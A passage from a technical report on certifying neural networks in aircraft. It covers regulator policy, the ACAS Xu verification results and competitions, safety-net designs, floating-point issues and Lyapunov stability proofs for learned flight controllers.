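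The team generated about 1,000 labelled images of signs at four airports in a flight simulator and kept 500, using 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for tuning and 30 per cent for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. A detection counted as correct if the network identified the type of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half. The team set an arbitrary requirement of 95 per cent, and the network scored above 99 per cent on the combined test images.

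They then went through the eleven development and verification objectives that apply at level D:

| Level D objectives | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Wrote requirements for the network and counted the training images as part of them |
| Report requirements added during development to the safety assessment | Treated every requirement as an added one; did no formal safety assessment |
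| Make the requirements accurate, consistent and traceable to the system level | Used one set of requirements for both levels; reviewed the images by hand |
| Show that the program meets the requirements | Tested it on an ordinary PC |
| Show that the program is robust | Tested it in poor light and poor visibility, and on text that was not a sign |
| Cover every requirement with tests | Sorted the test images into folders named after requirements and reviewed them |
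| Define the architecture, load the program on the aircraft's computer and check that it works there | Left these out, on the ground that ordinary methods suffice |

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all the necessary level D objectives. That is plausible, but largely because level D does not require the steps that don't work for a neural network. Low-level requirements and structural coverage begin at level C, where the team found the objectives problematic.

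Counting training images as requirements is also a generous reading of the standard, because an ordinary requirement covers a whole class of cases, while a training image gives the right answer for only one scene.

The test evidence is also thin. Even a perfect score on 50 independent real images with one sign each would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the network detects at least 94.2 per cent of signs, just short of the requirement. The team also retrained the network several times after it did poorly on the test images, so those images were no longer independent of the network. Repeated testing and retraining did expose labelling errors and conditions with too little training data. This evidence may be enough for a system that only reads signs aloud.

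### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

In a real project that went further, Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best cruise altitude for an airliner. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company chose such a minor function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a network needs.

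Collins submitted a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a particular project. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network even though it was only one part of a larger program.

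An agreed method of compliance is not an approval of the equipment, and Bezzecchi and colleagues give no error figures for the network. Still, the case shows that DO-178C and the rules around it do not entirely exclude learned parameters.

Unlike the runway-sign network, the cruise-level network can also be checked against an original algorithm that computes the right answer for any input. Developers can compare the two at as many points as their resources allow. In its roadmap, the FAA lists using a network to solve known equations faster as one of three uses it expects to study. A network that copied an existing flight control law could be checked in the same way, although it would need much stronger evidence.

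### What regulators would accept in December 2026

EASA, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, "will initially accept only applications" whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items, use supervised learning and were fully trained before installation. The agency's reasons are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Making a learned item a small part of a larger system does not avoid the limit, because the item must still meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

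EASA has since published two proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was still moving toward these domain-specific requirements.

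NPA 2025-07 probably keeps the exclusion of levels A and B. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024. Valot and colleagues describe that guidance as limited to major and minor failure conditions, which correspond to levels C and D. EASA's public summary of the proposal mentions no change to that limit.

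The other proposal is a new version of the Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03. It came out on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" AI, in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent.

EASA's AI levels describe the role of people, whereas assurance levels depend on the consequences of failure. A small drone that flies itself over an empty field could be Level 3 but need only modest assurance, while an instrument that guides a pilot's landing in fog could be Level 1 and still be able to cause a crash. Allowing Level 3 systems therefore does not mean allowing items at assurance level A or B, and EASA's announcement of Issue 03 does not mention any such change.

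The addition of reinforcement learning matters more for flight control, because developers often train neural controllers that way. EASA's initial policy excludes a level A controller trained by reinforcement learning because of both its level and its training method, but excludes one trained to copy an existing controller only because of its level. If Issue 03 becomes final, the objection to the training method may weaken while the limit on levels remains.

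The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unpublished. A first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments until mid-September of that year. EUROCAE still gives 31 December 2026 as its target date, and lists a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

SAE International and EUROCAE say they capped the first edition at level C to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They have announced no date for levels A and B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels.

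It is less clear whether EASA has approved any learned system. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work lists five publications and projects but no approved product. That omission is only weak evidence that no approval exists, because the summary is not a list of certificates. Under EASA's stated policy, any approval so far should be for level C or below.

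The FAA has set no formal ceiling on criticality, but it encourages applicants to start with less critical functions. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency promised a draft policy statement and a draft memo on machine learning by the end of that year, and position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, which would tell all applicants what the agency accepts. The FAA does not appear to have published general guidance of that kind since.

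The FAA's research has moved faster than its guidance, as its level A runway-alignment study shows. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification.

### "Never" or "not yet"

The ceiling is provisional. EASA's policy includes the word "initially", and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the agency to revisit it as assurance techniques improve. The industry committee calls its limit a feature of the first edition. The FAA also assumes that the limit can move, since it gives an estimate of 2027 to 2029 for highly critical frozen models. None of them argues that a learned model could never perform a level A function.

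EASA remarks in Issue 02 that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants toward knowledge-based AI, in which engineers write the rules and facts that the system reasons with.

Regulators hope to approve machine learning for more critical functions gradually, using experience with minor ones to prepare. That experience will teach them how to audit training data and check the copy of the network installed on the aircraft, but it will do much less to show that a flight-critical network is safe. A thousand networks that recommend cruise levels could work well for years without revealing whether a different network might command full elevator in some rare state. At levels A and B, regulators still need evidence to replace what reviewers learn by reading code and confirming that every part can be traced to a requirement. The most obvious candidate is a proof about the finished network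 that covers every input in its operating region.

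## Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have tried hardest to produce such proofs for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Other software moves the control surfaces, so ACAS Xu belongs to the outer loop. Its experimental networks are an unusually favourable case because they are small, their weights are fixed, and a table of correct answers already exists.

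### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, the planned successor to the TCAS collision-warning system that large airliners must carry. About once a second, it reads seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

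The developers did not write rules for choosing among the five. They built a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state and puts a cost on collisions and unnecessary alerts. Dynamic programming then gives every advisory a score in every state:

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The score of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is its immediate cost $c$ plus the average future cost, assuming the best choice at every later step. The computer calculates the scores backwards from the end of an encounter, and the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

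These scores take up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Developers thinned out the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes of working memory.

Developers therefore trained networks to approximate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that later researchers have studied most. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes and about 13,300 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter the whole set fits into 2.4 megabytes.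 Early results suggested that the networks saved memory without making the system less safe.

### How a verifier searches a network

A verifier is a program that searches a given region of a network's inputs for one that violates a given property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for the whole region, including the inputs that nobody tested.

The search is possible because a ReLU node has only two modes. It is either on and outputs its weighted sum, or off and outputs zero. Once the verifier assumes a mode for every node, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the conditions for those modes are linear inequalities. Linear programming can then quickly determine whether any input satisfies the inequalities and violates the property. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ combinations of modes, about $2\times10^{90}$, so a verifier cannot try them all.

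A network with two nodes shows how a verifier avoids most of this work. Let

$$y=\max(0,\;x-0.4)+\max(0,\;0.8-x),$$

with $x$ between 0 and 1, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.2. The verifier first bounds each node separately. The first node outputs at most 0.6 and the second at most 0.8, so $y$ is at most 1.4, which is not good enough. The bound is too high because the first node reaches its maximum at $x=1$ and the second at $x=0$.

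The verifier now splits the problem on the first node. If that node is off, $x$ is at most 0.4 and $y$ is at most 0.8. If it is on, $x$ is at least 0.4, so the second node outputs at most 0.4 and $y$ is at most 1.0. Both bounds are below 1.2, which completes the proof without splitting on the second node. This method is called branch and bound.

Tighter bounds can make even the first split unnecessary. A ReLU curve never rises above the straight line between its endpoints, so over this range the first node is at most $0.6x$ and the second at most $0.8(1-x)$. Adding these gives $y\le0.8-0.2x$, so $y$ never exceeds 0.8. The strongest current verifiers carry linear bounds of this kind through all the layers and split only where the bounds remain too loose.

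No known verifier is fast on every network, and Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof starts from a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions, each naming three statements, at least one of which must be true. The same statements, or their opposites, appear in many conditions, and the task is to make every condition hold at once. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU node can check a condition on the statements $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

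$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

This gives 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for $n$ conditions gives $n$ only if every condition holds, so asking whether the network can output $n$ amounts to solving the logic problem. (A few extra nodes force each input to be close to 0 or 1.)

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. But this difficulty concerns the hardest cases, and a network trained to avoid collisions need not be one of them.

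### From days to minutes

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily lets a node's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the problem into cases for that node only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for the bounds to determine which case applied to each of the others.

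They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These are seven of them:

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; violated in 35 | 23 hours |
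| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in 1 network | 11 hours |

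The developers judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may do so even when the intruder is far away. The violation after "weak left", however, was a fitting error, in which the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

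Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that still includes these networks. The ten properties make 186 problems, because the first four apply to all 45 networks. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three of the thirteen tools solved all 186, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex could not solve. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47. One of the three, vibecheck, came second in the whole contest. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

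The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These included 160 of 200 problems about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, roughly 200 to 300 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. But each of those problems covered only slight changes to one image, while an ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the range of distances, angles and speeds. The size of network a verifier can handle is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the input region.

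### Two kinds of network at Boeing

Boeing's experience shows how much the number of inputs matters. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied a verifier called Venus to two of the company's networks. One network, which has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 128 nodes, predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. If the predicted probability is too high, the aircraft abandons the landing.

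The researchers used Venus to check whether small changes to the inputs could reverse the network's decision in 50 simulated situations that ended in a collision and 50 that did not. Each check took less than a second. None of the 50 safe situations produced a false alarm. The smallest changes they tried could stop the network from giving a warning in two of the collision situations, and the largest could do so in five.

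Boeing's other network has about 100,000 nodes and identifies people and vehicles in camera images. Given two hours per image, Venus proved that the network's answer was stable for all 20 images when no input value changed by more than 0.0001. When values could change by up to 0.001, it proved stability for six images, found a wrong answer for two and ran out of time on the other twelve.

Even the proofs for the smaller network cover only the neighbourhoods of 100 sampled situations. Verifying whole regions can expose different faults. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, summarises work with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev on a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. Using a verifier called Marabou, they confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction. But they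 found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A person would expect the network to handle that case at least as reliably.

Cofer, who works at Collins Aerospace, proposed going beyond regulators' present limits and allowing simple networks even at level A. The networks could have only a few numerical inputs, with known ranges, and the developer would have to justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. The developer could do this with a formal proof, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing. Cofer did not think that complex networks, such as those that process images, could meet this standard yet.

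### Whole encounters

Most of the properties researchers have proved for ACAS Xu concern a single decision. A proof that the system will order a turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not show that the turn will be early enough, or that the next advisory won't reverse it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined whole encounters with the same 45 networks. They assumed easy conditions, in which the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly, both aircraft kept a constant speed and the intruder flew straight. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever the two came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

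Bak and Tran made the number of cases finite by rounding the state before each run of a network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to a 500-foot grid, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. One run of the network then gave the advisory for every state that rounded to the same values.

Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards. For each small group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones where the networks would have issued that advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. If no states remained, the rounded system could never reach that group of collisions. If the search got beyond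 60,760 feet, it had found a starting point that leads to a collision in the rounded system. They could then try that starting point on the original networks, without rounding.

The collision states formed 1,267,200 groups, and the search usually found a collision within a minute. Aircraft using the original networks also collided. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow unmanned aircraft. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear.

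In another, more worrying case, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from its path. The networks turned the aircraft back into that path and caused a collision that would not have happened without them.

In a third encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing wrapped around from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles are directly behind the aircraft, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in bearing a likely cause of the collision.

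Random simulation finds such cases slowly. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. In 150 million same-height simulations, no collision involved an unmanned aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backwards search found one at 882 feet per second.

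Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. When they restricted the unmanned aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they showed in 32 minutes that the rounded system avoided every collision in their model. The proof applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's software also rounds the inputs. The model checks for collisions only once a second, so at a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, the aircraft could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

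They tested the networks but not the table, so their results do not show that the networks copied the table badly. The table might contain the same turn commands for some of these encounters. If the table's range was too short, even a perfect copy would probably command the turn too late.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A proof about a network can also fail because of rounding. Many verification algorithms treat the network's calculations as exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds after almost every step. Suppose one layer of a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next layer subtracts it, and the aircraft's computer uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic would prove that every input between 1 and 2 gives an output of at least 1, but on the aircraft every one of those inputs would give 0.

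Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. But ACAS Xu picks the lowest of five scores, and where two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding error can change the advisory. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding never changes a score by more than 0.001, they can require the correct advisory's score to be lower than every other score by more than 0.002.

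The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

Rounding has also caused trouble in the verification contest. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and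 colleagues admit that the closest cases could still give different results on another computer.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a proof, so the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. An entry called SobolBox shows the weakness of this rule. It received no penalty for reporting that 115 properties held on the ACAS Xu networks, although it searches only a limited number of points, which its developer concedes is not a sound proof.

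For certification, a verifier should therefore produce a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. Researchers are developing such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues want the contest to require them eventually. Another option is a verifier that allows for rounding in its own bounds. PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

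### Safety nets

When a network replaces a table, engineers can correct the network's fitting errors without proving anything about its layers. They run the finished network on every entry in the table and store the entries where the two disagree as a "safety net". In flight, the software uses the safety net if it contains the current state and the network otherwise. This gives the table's answer for every entry even if the network is poor, but a poor network needs a larger safety net and so more memory.

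Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first systematic study of these designs, using simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They trained each network on its whole table and kept no examples back for testing. Overfitting did no harm, because the network would never receive an input outside the table. They tried several network designs and chose three hidden layers of 100 nodes for the horizontal system and five for the vertical one.

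| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement between network and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks agreed with the table on at least 97 per cent of entries, and the safety nets corrected the rest. Finding an advisory took less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation processor, but an avionics computer would be slower.

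Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB that they say a table-based ACAS X needs. On that basis, the horizontal system is about 860 times smaller and the vertical system is 18 times smaller.

The comparison is misleading because the simplified tables were never that large. The horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the table's dimensions. Its 2.15 million entries, each with five four-byte scores, would take about 41 MiB, so the true reduction is roughly ninefold. The system needs only the best advisory for each entry, not the scores. At one byte per advisory, a plain table would take 2.1 MiB, less than half as much as the networks and safety net together. The same table for the vertical system would take about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format could shrink their vertical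 system to about 20 MiB.

Networks could be more useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries, or more than a gigabyte even at one byte per entry. They warn that a full-scale safety net would also be considerably larger than theirs. The memory saving for a real system is unknown because nobody has built such a net yet.

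Their result for certification does not depend on the memory saving. The software rounds every input to a table entry, and the developers have checked every entry. No input is new, so the performance gap that EASA asks developers to limit is exactly zero and needs no statistical bound.

### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers only agreement with the table at its grid points. In flight, the software replaces the actual state with the nearest grid point before it chooses an advisory. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that moves its position sideways by about 1,570 feet, more than three times the radius that defines a near collision.

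The original table-based systems reduce this problem by interpolating the scores between grid points. A safety net that rounds can therefore give a different advisory from the original system, even though they agree at every grid point. Its developers would need to show that the rounded system is still safe over whole encounters, for instance with Bak and Tran's method.

An earlier design gave a stronger guarantee. According to Christensen and colleagues, Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced safety nets in 2021 and divided the range of inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advisory was consistent with the table for every input, including those between grid points. If the proof failed, the safety net stored the table's answer for that box. The two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. But the study covered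 only one pair of aircraft speeds and encounters in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation.

Checking grid points is much easier, because it only requires running the network. Engineers could use the Lipschitz bound described earlier to extend those checks to the space between the points, if the best score wins by a large enough margin. The margin shrinks to zero at the boundary between two advisories, so the safety net would have to cover the areas near it.

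### What the table cannot guarantee

Engineers can completely remove a network's fitting error, at least at the grid points, when a table already lists the outputs the network should reproduce. Curve fitting is then no longer a reason to reject the network. But the combined system still contains every mistake in the table. If the table is based on a model in which intruders rarely turn, and an intruder turns sharply, a perfect copy will give the same bad advice as the original.

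Whoever approves the system therefore still has to ask whether the table keeps aircraft apart. Engineers can investigate this with simulations and closed-loop analysis, as they would if the aircraft carried the table itself.

The same approach could work for a network that replaced a small gain schedule, with the schedule as its table. It would not work for a controller with nine inputs, whose grid would be far too large to check, or for most controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which have no table. For these controllers, engineers have to prove directly that the aircraft will stay within its limits and return to steady flight.

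## Stability proofs for learned controllers

An engineer without a table of correct commands can still ask whether the aircraft and the network together return to steady flight. Control theory's standard method of answering this for hand-written control laws also works for networks, because it uses only the command that the controller gives in each state.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

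Let zero be the target state, and let $x'=F(x)$ describe how the aircraft moves with its controller switched on. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target and satisfies two conditions at every other state in some region:

$$V(x)>0,\qquad V'=\nabla V(x)\cdot F(x)<0.$$

The second condition means that $V$ falls along every path. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system settles at the target. Engineers can rarely compute it exactly, so they look for a smaller set inside it. The states where $V$ is below some level $\rho$ form such a set if $V$ falls at all of them, because $V$ can then never rise back to $\rho$ along a path that starts there.

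The one-variable system $x'=x+u$ shows how the proof works. Suppose a network's command is $u=-2x+e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is its error, so that $x'=-x+e(x)$. Take $V=x^2/2$. If $|e(x)|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere, then

$$V'=x\,x'=-x^2+x\,e(x)\le-|x|\,(|x|-\varepsilon).$$

The derivative $V'$ is negative whenever $|x|$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, so the state ends up within $\varepsilon$ of zero. If the error also shrinks as the state nears zero, so that $|e(x)|\le c|x|$ for some $c$ below 1, then $V'\le-(1-c)x^2$ and the state converges to zero.

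A small average $e$ does not prove stability, because $V$ has to fall at every state on the path. At the narrow flaw at $x=0.5$ described earlier, $V$ rises, since $V'=0.5\times(-0.5+1)=+0.25$.

*Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind, in which a limit on the network's error gives a limit on the tracking error. The theorem does not ensure that the aircraft stays in the region where the limit holds, so engineers have to find the region of attraction separately.

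For any command $u(x)$, an engineer can check whether $x\,(x+u(x))$ is negative, even if there is no intended law. For the law $\hat u_2$ from the discussion of extrapolation, whose magnitude levels off at 2, the expression is negative for every nonzero $x$ between $-2$ and 2 but not outside that interval, so the interval is the law's region of attraction.

A barrier function $B$ proves that the state never enters a forbidden set. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) requires $B$ to be at least zero at every permitted starting state and negative at every forbidden one. Wherever $B\ge0$, its rate of change $B'$ must also satisfy $B'+\alpha(B)\ge0$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. This limits how fast $B$ can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as $B$ does, so $B$ never becomes negative.

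To forbid $x>1$ in the same system, let $B=1-x$ and $\alpha(B)=B$. Then $B'+B=1-e(x)$, so the proof works if the error never exceeds 1. The flaw at 0.5 raises the command by exactly 1, which is within this limit. A state that starts below 1 therefore never crosses 1, so the controller is safe in this sense, but it may not be stable because the state may never return to zero.

### Training a proof along with the controller

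There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function, and failing to find one does not show that a system is unstable. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $x_1'=-x_1+x_1x_2$, $x_2'=-x_2$, where every path converges to zero but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function. Researchers therefore often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function $V$, usually together with the controller.

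Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build one version of $V$ so that it is positive whatever the weights are. With the target at zero,

$$V(x)=|\phi(x)-\phi(0)|+\|(\eta I+R^{\top}R)\,x\|_1,$$

where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ is a table of trainable numbers and $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The first term is never negative, and the second is zero only at the target. Training then has to achieve only the decrease. Their model moves in time steps, and $V$ must shrink by at least a fixed fraction at each step.

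Their training program searches a box of states for places where $V$ fails to shrink enough. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. It adds the violating states it finds, called counterexamples, to the training data and then adjusts both networks. When the search stops finding counterexamples, the researchers run a verifier on the whole box. The quick search can miss violations, so only the verifier's result counts as a proof.

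Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box and then certified only the largest region $V<c$ that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues require $V$ to fall, and the next state to stay in the box, only where $V$ is below $\rho$. In a simple two-variable example, their method certifies a whole square, whereas the older approach certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the square's area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8 per cent of the box.

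The verifier is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest. It bounds the controller, the aircraft model and the values of $V$ before and after the step together, splitting the box into smaller ones where necessary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says it can process tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. The verifier reports the condition as verified, false or unknown.

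The Lyapunov conditions are hard to prove near the target because $V$ and its rate of change are both zero at the target, so even slightly loose bounds are inconclusive. Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of one in a million in their introductory example. Engineers can also use a different method near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a magnetically levitated iron ball. A solver proves the Lyapunov conditions over a wider region, and a standard linear calculation shows that the ball is stable close to its target height.

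Yarbrough and colleagues make the check easier by using a ReLU network for $V$, so its slope is constant within each linear region. Checking the corners of each region is enough to show that $V$ is positive, and the verifier then only has to bound the aircraft's equations multiplied by a fixed slope. In their two-variable example, an early candidate with eight nodes divided the space into 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The verifier returns a counterexample from each failed region for the next round of training. Even so, they prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so its worst cases are as hard as those of the verification problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

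A candidate $V$ can come from any source, provided that the checker is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model writes the candidate, and a solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it.

### The largest systems verified so far

In 2024, Yang and colleagues proved stability for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They also gave the first stability proof for a neural controller on a quadrotor that had to estimate its own state. That quadrotor sensed its surroundings with six lidar beams. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* calls the experiments modest and lists stability in strong gusts as future work.

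So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to fly a simulated F-16 fighter with 17 state variables. The jet had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground while staying inside a corridor 400 feet wide. It stayed safe in 82.3 per cent of runs and settled in 84.3 per cent. A controller trained with a competing method was about as safe, but the jet settled in only 1.2 per cent of runs. Some of the failed runs may have started in states from which no controller could have saved the jet. So and Fan proved nothing about states they did not simulate, and they say that errors in the aircraft model could make the controller unsafe or unstable.

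In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) made verification much faster by training the networks on the verifier's own bounds, so that they learn to be easy to verify as well as stable. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) used a similar idea in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* to verify a flight example with ten state variables, which appears to be the largest so far.

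| Source | Simulated aircraft | State variables | Range of states examined | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Box around hover | 1.1 hours | Stability proved |
| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Within 0.75 m of the target on each axis, any tilt, up to 4 m/s on each axis | 49 seconds | Stability proved in a region 16 times larger |
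| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar | 8, including estimation errors | Box around level flight | 8.9 hours | Stability proved |
| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar | 8, including estimation errors | Within 10 cm of the target height, tilt up to 36 degrees | 0.8 hours | Stability proved in a region 164 times larger |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | Within 10 m and 5 m/s on each axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees | 644 seconds, including training | Convergence of nearby paths proved while they stay in the region |
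| So and Fan | F-16 | 17 | Low-altitude corridor | Not applicable | Simulation only |

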